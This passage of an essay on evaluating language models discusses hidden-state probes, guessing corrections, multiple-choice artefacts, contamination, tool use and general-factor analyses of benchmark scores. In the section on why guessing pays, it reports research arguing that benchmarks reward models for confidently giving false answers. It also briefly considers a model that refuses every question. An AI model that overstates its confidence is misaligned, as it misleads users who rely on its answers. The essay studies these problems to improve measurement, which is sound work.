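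These were artificial problems in which the prompt contained everything the model needed, so the result may not carry over to remembered facts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge. A simple readout of the hidden states did worse than the model's choice of letter for every model on all three benchmarks, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, the readout did better for 11 of the 12 models.

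Supporters of hidden knowledge reply that multiple choice supplies the right answer, which removes the difficulty that Gekhman and colleagues were studying. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with the models' output probabilities. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list. The signal is therefore useful to someone with access to the hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model can use it unaided.

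A probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as learning which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was right by at most about 3 percentage points once the researchers controlled for features of the prompt. The ranking measure is less prone to this problem because it compares answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions but could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

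*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the signal is specific to a model by trying to predict its mistakes from another model's hidden states. This usually worked about as well as using the model's own. The model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but not in mathematics. This fits the idea that a model's hidden states contain traces of its own memory, but the effect is much too small to show that the model knows most of the answers it gets wrong.

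Reasoning is better evidence of knowledge than a probe, because the model produces the answer itself. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may be ordinary stored facts that the right prompt would bring out.

### What a score leaves out

A benchmark score depends on the type of question. *KGQuiz* (Bai, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on three collections of facts in five formats. OpenAI's Curie had one of the worst average ranks on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, but the best average rank when the models had to write down facts about a given subject. Small changes of wording may matter less than they used to, at least on average. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and everyday wording in 104 comparisons.

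The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly each time. If it gets eight attempts, it will pass 83% of the time if it needs only one right answer, but only 1% of the time if it needs more than half of them to be right.

The reasoning budget, which is how much a model may write before it answers, can change which model scores higher. On WikiProfile, GPT-4.1 knew 66% of the facts without reasoning and GPT-5 knew 62%. When the facts they knew only with reasoning are included, GPT-4.1 knew 77% and GPT-5 knew 84%. The two models had encoded almost the same share of the facts.

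A model with a published score of 62% could therefore have stored nearly all the facts on the test, if the report omits the prompt, the number of attempts and the reasoning budget. If the model's right answers were not lucky guesses, the score is a rough minimum for how much it has stored, but it is weak evidence about what is missing. An examiner who wants to show that a fact is missing has to try different wordings, allow reasoning and ask many times. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the chance of a right answer on any one attempt is probably below 0.3%, but this limit applies only to that prompt and that amount of reasoning.

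## Does a right answer show that something is known?

A candidate who knows nothing about Mongolia has a one-in-four chance of picking its capital from a list of four cities, and a better chance if she recognises two of them as the capitals of France and Japan. Another candidate may have seen the question before the exam, and a third may have looked up the answer on a phone. If they answer correctly, all three get the same mark as someone who knew the answer. A language model can get undeserved marks in much the same ways.

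### Correcting for guesses

The classical correction for guessing assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Suppose that a test has n questions with k options each, and that she knows K of the answers. She guesses on the other n − K questions and gets one in k of them right, so her number of wrong answers is

W = (n − K)(k − 1)/k.

For every k − 1 wrong guesses, there should be one lucky guess. Subtracting the lucky guesses from R, her number of right answers, gives

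K = R − W/(k − 1).

With four options, 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, her corrected score is 60 − 40/3 ≈ 46.7. On this account, she guessed on about 53.3 questions and got 13.3 of them right. The 13.3 is an average, and luck would typically move her corrected score by about 4 points either way.

The correction can change the ranking only when some people leave questions blank, because if everyone answers every question, whoever has more right answers also has fewer wrong ones. A candidate with 58 right, 20 wrong and 22 blank has a corrected score of 51.3, which puts him ahead of the candidate with 60 right.

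The correction gives too much credit when candidates can rule out some of the options. Suppose someone knows only 20 of the answers but can rule out two wrong options on each of the other 80 questions. She gets half of those right, so she also ends up with 60 right and 40 wrong, and the formula credits her with 46.7 known answers. The formula can also give too little credit when wrong options are convincing. Suppose a man knows 55 answers but is misled so often on the other 45 questions that he gets only five of them right. He has the same score of 60 right and 40 wrong, so the formula credits him with 46.7 known answers as well.

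Whether 46.7 is too high a score for the woman who knows 20 answers depends on how we count partial knowledge. Knowing the answer to a four-option question counts as 2 bits, and narrowing it down to two options counts as 1. She knows 20 answers and has narrowed the other 80 questions to two options, so she has 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120 bits. Someone who knows 46.7 answers and nothing about the rest has about 93.

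The formula assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022) write in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* that this assumption "hardly ever holds". They point out that even well-written options may appeal to different people, depending on what each has learned.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Asking for written answers makes lucky guesses much less likely, but it may also change what the test measures. To find out, Goecke and colleagues took 72 questions from the pool that Steger and colleagues had written. In their first study, 142 people answered all 72 online. Each person got a third as multiple choice with four options, a third with an empty box, and a third with an empty box and a hint, such as the first letter of the answer.

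The format affected scores considerably. Under the researchers' statistical model, an average participant has about a 55% chance of answering an average question correctly with multiple choice, 32% with a hint and 21% with neither. Blind guessing explains only part of the advantage of multiple choice. Someone who could write down 21% of the answers and guessed at the rest would get about 41% right. The other 14 points or so presumably come from people eliminating options and recognising answers they could not recall.

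The second study tested whether the format also changed how people ranked. The researchers had 300 people answer 24 questions in each format, and inferred a latent trait for each format. The traits were almost perfectly correlated, and a model with a single trait fitted the answers about as well as one with a separate trait for each format. Separate traits for natural sciences, social sciences, humanities and life sciences did improve the fit. Goecke and colleagues conclude that format doesn't matter for comparing people's factual knowledge, and they recommend multiple choice because it is cheaper to score.

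Those correlations are corrected for measurement error, so two actual tests of 24 questions could still rank people differently. The finding also applies only to short factual answers. Goecke and colleagues cite earlier research in which multiple-choice scores explained only half the variation in scores on essay-like questions.

### Answering without the question

The options in a multiple-choice test can also reveal the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions left out of its training.

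| Benchmark | Options per question | Chance | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 57 tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a version with more answer options. Under the classical correction for guessing, this model would be credited with knowing about 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro, although it had not read any of the questions.

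Chandak and colleagues' model could choose right options without seeing the question because right and wrong options tend to differ in ways unrelated to it. In MMLU-Pro, for example, a language model wrote the extra wrong options. In the original TruthfulQA, the right option was often the odd one out of the four. TruthfulQA later reduced the options to two to prevent this, but the model still reached 83%.

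Benchmarks of common sense have had similar problems. In one example, a tree has fallen through a roof, the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the model must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A model can choose the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a 2021 study in which researchers turned such sentences into nonsense. RoBERTa, a language model, still gave the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give no more than 50%.

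These experiments show that a model can get a good score without the knowledge a test is supposed to measure, but they don't show that any particular model got its score that way. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to exploit the answer options. Before that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions. A model that can see the question may not exploit the options at all.

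In their other experiments, which are more relevant to ordinary scores, they removed the answer options and had models write their own answers. Another model then compared these with the reference answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 percentage points, and the best model got 60%. The ranking of the 17 models also changed, as it did on MMLU-Pro. Several commercial models moved up, and some open-weight models dropped sharply.

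To see which format was more accurate, Chandak and colleagues used a rule-based program to check one model's written answers to mathematics problems. They then measured agreement with the program's results on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26, while a small language model that compared the written answers with the reference answers scored 0.97. Most of the multiple-choice errors gave the tested model credit for problems it had not solved in writing.

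In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) found that shuffling the answer options on MMLU, or always putting the right answer under the same letter, consistently changed the ranking of the models.

Format may matter more for models than for people because developers train models in such different ways. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models moved up because their developers had optimised them for conversation. Most adults have had plenty of practice at both kinds of question at school. The studies' different methods may also explain the difference in results. Goecke and colleagues allowed for measurement error and compared people whose knowledge varied widely. Chandak and colleagues compared the models' raw scores, and models with similar scores can easily change places. Some of the changes were statistically significant, however, so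 the result for people is not a good reason to trust multiple-choice rankings of models.

### Why guessing pays

On most tests, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. A test-taker who is 5% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.05 points for giving it and none for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

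Kalai and colleagues argue that language models hallucinate, or confidently state false things, partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Developers want high benchmark scores, and a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that such a reply might score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

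A penalty for wrong answers can make honesty the better policy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the test-taker's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). An examiner who wants answers only from test-takers with confidence above t therefore sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

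c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

The classical correction is a special case of this rule. With four options, it deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so the threshold is 25%. Blind guesses gain nothing on average, but a candidate who can rule out even one option should guess.

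Some national exams, including India's JEE and NEET, penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Candidates learn the rule from the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark prompts to include the confidence threshold for answering too, because a model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 1 point but not if it is 3.

Even with a clear rule, a penalised score depends on both what test-takers know and how they act on it. Suppose two candidates are certain of the same 50 answers and 60% sure of another 30. The cautious one answers only the 50, while the bold one answers all 80 and gets 68 right and 12 wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, they get 50 and 68. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, they get 50 and 56, so the bold candidate's lead shrinks from 18 points to 6.

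### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that uses a penalty of 1 point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search engine or other tools. The prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, but it did not give a threshold. Another model graded the replies, and each model's score on the index was

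100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/(all questions).

Refusals and partly correct answers count as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and only three of the 36 models scored above 0. These are the results for three of the leading models, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the published rates:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
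| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) lists Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top three models by plain accuracy, and Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 as the top three on its index.

Claude scores higher than Grok if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points, and lower if the penalty is smaller. A penalty of 1 makes sense for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one. A doctor checking a dose might want a much larger penalty, and someone looking for ideas to check later might want none.

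Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would score 0 and rank fourth. Such a model may be safer to use than one that is usually wrong, but we can't tell from its refusals what it knows. The index therefore measures how far a user can rely on a model's answers, while accuracy comes closer to measuring how much the model can recall.

Models can also improve on the index without becoming more cautious. The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 and that its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it gave roughly as many wrong answers as Grok 4 but many more right ones.

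Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. In early December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on both measures, with 79% accuracy and an index score of 67. On the previous set of questions, *AA-Omniscience* showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead on the index by 44 to 43, although Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

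The scores for Fable 5.2 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so more than half of these failures were wrong answers. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest, at 8%, and it is a very small model if its name gives its size in billions of parameters. A model can achieve a low rate by refusing whenever it is unsure, however little it knows. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its general index of model ability.

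### Questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when items from a test appear in the text a model was trained on. Many benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect training text. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, in GPT-4's training data. Most developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for contamination.

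What a leaked answer proves depends on the question. If a model learned the name of a band's bassist from a leaked quiz, it does know his name, just as a person would. But the quiz was supposed to represent thousands of other questions about music, and the model's success on this one no longer says much about the rest. The problem is worse for a mathematics question, because a model that has memorised the answer may be unable to solve another problem of the same kind. (Practising on similar problems is different, since it can improve the ability itself.)

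One way to detect contamination is to publish some of the questions and keep the others private. Suppose a model would normally get 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, for a net score of 40. If it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the public questions, its net score would be 52 on the public set and 40 on the private set.

Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that publication had helped. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so large exceptions are unlikely. The comparison would not reveal a leak that affected both sets equally. Even private questions are not completely safe, because testing a commercial model normally requires sending them to its developer's computers.

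Another approach is to keep making new questions. Sharma and colleagues wrote a program that does this automatically. It finds sentences about a topic in scientific papers, cuts each one off just before a technical term, and checks how highly a model ranks the missing term among all possible continuations. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after the word "Experience", and the missing term is "Replay". In a test, results from the program's questions correlated at 0.99 with results from questions based on a textbook.

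The program can use papers published after a model was trained, so the model need not have seen the sentences before. But Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments on a public collection of 1.56 million papers that some of the models may well have trained on. Completing a phrase correctly is also limited evidence of knowledge, because someone who has often read "experience replay" can finish the phrase without being able to explain it.

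Examiners can also change a familiar task so that a memorised answer no longer works. Ananya describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in ordinary base 10 and in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. GPT-4 did better than chance in both bases but far better in base 10. This suggests that its skill depended partly on familiar examples, although most people would also find base 9 harder.

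### Answers found with tools

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. "With tools" means the model could use other software, typically a search engine or a program that runs calculations.

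When a model can use tools such as web search, its score measures how well the model and its tools perform together. For many users this is the more useful figure, since they will have the same tools. But it doesn't measure how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions from memory and finds the answers to another 24 online, while a second answers 20 from memory and finds 54. Both score 74%, but the first would do far better without an internet connection.

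Search also creates a new form of contamination, because a model may find a page that contains the test question and its answer, even if its training data contained no test questions. An examiner can look for this by checking which pages the model opened, or prevent it by blocking sites that publish the answers.

Running the same questions with and without tools would show how much the tools contribute. Artificial Analysis runs a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Half of them test knowledge and half test reasoning, so a low score on one half could at least indicate what kind of help the model needs. Artificial Analysis's percentages are not directly comparable with the 74.2% because the questions differ.

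How much a model gains from tools depends partly on what it already knows. When a user asks about "MCP", the model has to recognise that this probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, a mistake that a better search engine would not correct.

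### Evidence for what a benchmark measures

Comparing formats, hiding the question and keeping some items private can all provide evidence of construct validity. If a model scores well above chance without seeing the questions, its score on the full test is weaker evidence of knowledge. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. The others may still measure what their makers intended, but users haven't been given evidence that they do.

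## Do different abilities rise and fall together?

People who know a lot about one subject tend to know a little more than average about others, as the German test of 19 categories found. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that, similarly, people who do well on one mental test usually do better than average on the rest. Nearly all the correlations between tests are therefore positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Language models show this pattern more strongly than people do.

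Scores on different tests are correlated, but not perfectly, so a single ranking depends partly on which tests the examiner chose. It would depend almost entirely on that choice if the scores were unrelated, and one test would do as well as fifty if they were perfectly correlated. The cause of the correlations also matters, because two abilities that share a cause should keep improving together, but two that merely happened to improve at the same time may not.

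### Spearman's general factor

Spearman, as Shalizi (2007) describes in *g, a Statistical Myth*, explained a student's mark in English as the sum of a general factor that counts in every subject, a specific factor that counts only in English, and luck. A mark in mathematics has the same general factor but its own specific factor. Because the specific factors are unrelated, any correlation between the two subjects must come from the general factor, which psychologists now call g.

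The theory makes a precise prediction. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Here are some invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | History | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| History | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
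| Puzzles | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Nobody can observe the general factor directly, but we can work out the loadings from the table. If v, a and h are the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and history, then va = 0.72, vh = 0.63 and ah = 0.56, so

v² = (va × vh)/ah = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81,

and v is 0.9. The other loadings are 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for history and 0.6 for puzzles.

We can check this result by replacing history with the fourth test, puzzles, which gives 0.72 × 0.54/0.48, also 0.81. If arithmetic and puzzles had correlated at 0.65 instead of 0.48, the result would have been 0.60, and a single general factor could not have explained the table.

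The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the general factor accounts for. The four squares average 0.575, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the variation in these tests. Once we control for the factor, the tests are no longer correlated with each other.

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding loadings like these. Real correlations never fit perfectly, so the methods find the loadings that come closest, and they can use several factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variation as possible. In the example, this sum, called the first component, would account for 67% of the variation. This is more than the general factor does, because the component also picks up some of the variation that belongs to single tests.

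Spearman's own data fitted his theory well, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not, because some tests were still correlated after researchers accounted for the general factor, g. Later psychologists added narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, and kept g for what all the tests share. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on a wide range of tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and that g accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. Shalizi puts the typical share at around a third.

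### A summary or a cause?

A general factor may only summarise the correlations between abilities, or it may cause those correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the first "psychometric g" and the second "psychological g", which would be a real capacity such as the speed or efficiency of a person's brain.

Shalizi shows the difference by analysing ten features of different car models. The leading factor rose with price, weight, length and engine size and fell with fuel economy, so it roughly corresponds to the car's size. Knowing it helps to predict a car's horsepower, but it is a weighted sum of the measurements, not a part of the car that produces them.

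His main argument is that a positive manifold guarantees a general factor. Whenever all the correlations are positive, it follows from algebra that some single factor has a positive loading on every test. Finding one is therefore no evidence of a common cause. Nor is it surprising if the factor accounts for much of the variation. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first component must account for at least

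(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the total, which is 54% for 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.5. Shalizi had a computer make up a thousand sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation.

None of this rules out g as a cause. Shalizi compares the argument from factor analysis to a watch stopped at 12, which gives no evidence about the time even if it happens to be noon.

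Defenders of g also have evidence beyond a single table of correlations. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. It also seems to be much the same whichever tests psychologists use. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed three sets of tests taken by 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart. One set had 14 short tests of abilities such as spelling and memory for digits. Another had 17, many involving rotating, folding or matching shapes. The third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose 11 tests include general information, mental arithmetic and putting pictures in order. The researchers calculated a general factor separately for each set, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

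If g depended on one designer's choice of tests, the three factors should have differed. The correlations are between estimated factors, which leave out measurement error and narrower abilities, so people's total scores on the three sets would agree less closely. However, psychologists made all three sets, and Shalizi complains that they accept something as an intelligence test only if it correlates well with existing ones. Selecting tests this way strengthens the general factor. In one of his random examples, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the factor's share of the variation from 56% to 68%.

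A summary can also predict things without causing them. Shalizi imagines combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks into one score. This score would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would conclude that a single trait produces all three.

### Correlation without a common cause

In the 1910s Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if the mind consists of many small, independent abilities. In his model, each test draws on a sample of these abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If each test score is the sum of 100 equally important abilities and the two tests have 40 in common, their correlation is 0.4.

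Shalizi simulated a version of this with 11 tests and 1,000 imaginary people. The tests drew on 2,766 abilities: 500 that several tests could use, and the rest specific to one test each. The abilities were all independent and equally important. Yet a single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in the scores, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Over a thousand repetitions with new random samples, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variation on average.

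The algebra shows why. If one test uses s₁ of the 500 shared abilities and another uses s₂, they have about s₁s₂/500 in common. If the tests use n₁ and n₂ abilities in total, their correlation is therefore about

s₁s₂/(500√(n₁n₂)) = [s₁/√(500n₁)] × [s₂/√(500n₂)].

This is the product of one number for each test, exactly as in Spearman's theory. One simulated test used 478 shared abilities and 28 of its own, so its loading should be about 0.95. The software's estimate was 0.955.

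Thomson's model would also explain why the three test sets produced the same g. If all the sets draw on the same pool of abilities, tests from different sets overlap as much, on average, as tests from the same set, so their general factors should be nearly identical. The finding is good evidence that g doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, but it isn't good evidence that g is a single thing. Thomson's model can't be quite right as it stands, though, because, as Shalizi admits, a single factor fits the scores it produces too well, and real intelligence tests need more than one.

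Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the theory of mutualism, in which abilities become correlated because they help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary learns more history from books, and reading history teaches her more words. If two abilities, A and B, start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and each then gains half of the other's initial level, they become A + B/2 and B + A/2. These new levels have a correlation of 0.8, although nothing caused both abilities to be high at the start.

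Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's model but gives a special role to a few general processes, such as keeping information in mind. Most difficult tasks need several abilities, which often include these processes. Shalizi agrees that if g corresponds to anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity.

These theories can produce similar correlations, so collecting more correlations is unlikely to decide between them, but experiments might. If someone practises arithmetic, Spearman's theory implies that her vocabulary should stay the same unless the practice has changed the general factor. Under mutualism, the benefit should gradually spread to other abilities. Under Thomson's model, it should reach whichever tests use the abilities she has trained. Such experiments take years with children, but developers can retrain a language model in far less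 time.

### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find how models' abilities are related. It analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive, averaging 0.56. But the researchers concluded that three factors described the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variation.

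Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability. But the study had almost as many tasks as models, so its estimates were uncertain. The three-factor model scored only 0.70 on a common index of fit, for which 0.9 is usually the minimum. The researchers then tried a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found nearly the same three groups of tasks.

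Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and then removed near-copies. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

The correlations may be higher partly because models don't get tired and can take long tests, where luck has little effect on the scores. The longest test had 10,042 questions. But on the six shortest tests, with no more than about 50 questions each, the average correlation was still 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests do, with nothing on spatial reasoning. And Ilić and Gignac had dropped questions on which higher-scoring models did no better than the others, which made the remaining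 questions more consistent with one another.

Even with correlations this high, one factor was not enough. We can divide two of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and two of the elementary mathematics tests into two pairs in three ways. If there were only a general factor, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs would give the same answer each time, the product of all four loadings. Instead, the products are 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.59, 0.58 × 0.47 ≈ 0.27 and 0.37 × 0.69 ≈ 0.26. The common-sense tests have far more in common than a general factor can explain. To get an acceptable fit, Ilić and Gignac had to allow for three pairs of especially similar tests and add a factor for knowledge and reading.

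### Mixing weak and strong systems

Samples of language models often combine tiny, outdated systems with much better ones. This alone can produce a strong correlation between abilities that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that four weak models and four strong ones take two tests:

| Models | Scores on the two tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four weak | 20 and 20; 20 and 40; 40 and 20; 40 and 40 | 0 |
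| Four strong | 60 and 60; 60 and 80; 80 and 60; 80 and 80 | 0 |
| All eight | All of the above | 0.8 |

Within either group, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. In the combined sample it does, because a model that scores 80 on one test is in the strong group and so probably did well on the other test too. The gap between the groups accounts for 400 of each test's variance of 500, so the correlation across all eight models is 400/500, or 0.8. Combining the groups can even hide a trade-off. If the correlation within each group were −0.5, the correlation across all eight would still be 0.7.

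Kearns suspected that model size had this effect. In the thesis on construct validity cited earlier, he analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including logical deduction, spotting sarcasm and counting objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, he then fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. After this adjustment, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one between people's test scores.

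Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for size. An ordinary factor analysis of his own data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Transforming the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100% broke up this factor, and the three largest factors then had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to the model barely changed these shares, to 41%, 36% and 14%, so the breakup of the dominant factor isn't strong evidence for his view.

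### Are models becoming more specialised?

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years has the same problem as one that covers many sizes. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and compared periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that early developers all built larger models and used more data, while later ones specialised in different ways, for example by training models to reason at length.

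Four models are far too few to establish this. A stronger comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models from each of two consecutive periods. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. But even with seven models, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. The share could also have fallen because most models scored close to the maximum on a benchmark. The remaining differences are then small and depend more on luck, which lowers correlations even if the models haven't become more specialised.

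Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs. He subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. But the subtraction almost guarantees negative correlations. Because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, the average correlation must therefore be about −0.25. The few positive correlations are more informative. Two difficult benchmarks of mathematics and science were positively correlated, as were one of school arithmetic and one of programming.

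His most useful result may come from removing a steady improvement over time from the scores of 19 models. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark tended to be so on the others too.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in a larger collection of benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the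 component "Claudiness".

Many models were missing scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they were. Still, the result fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents, which suggests that a company's priorities can show up in its models' scores.

### Zhu's two tests

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether a buyer who knows a model's average score also needs to look at separate benchmarks for office work or programming. The data came from a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which contained 421 configurations with enough scores to use. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis had run all 12 benchmarks itself, which makes the scores easier to compare than figures from different developers.

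Eight of the benchmarks cover areas such as science, factual knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four economic because their tasks resemble paid work. GDPval, for example, rates models by comparing their work on professional tasks head to head, and τ³-Banking tests whether an agent can carry out banking procedures correctly. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

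Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The second figure adds little to the first, since an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 tests implies a first component of about 81% by the earlier formula. (The match isn't exact because Zhu's average is of correlations between ranks.)

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with a pass mark for each, about an hour before downloading the scores. One was that models' scores on the leading factor would track their release dates. They did, with release date accounting for about half of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. With three factors, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of 14.9 points was just short of the pass mark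 of 15, but the small shortfall means little because the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

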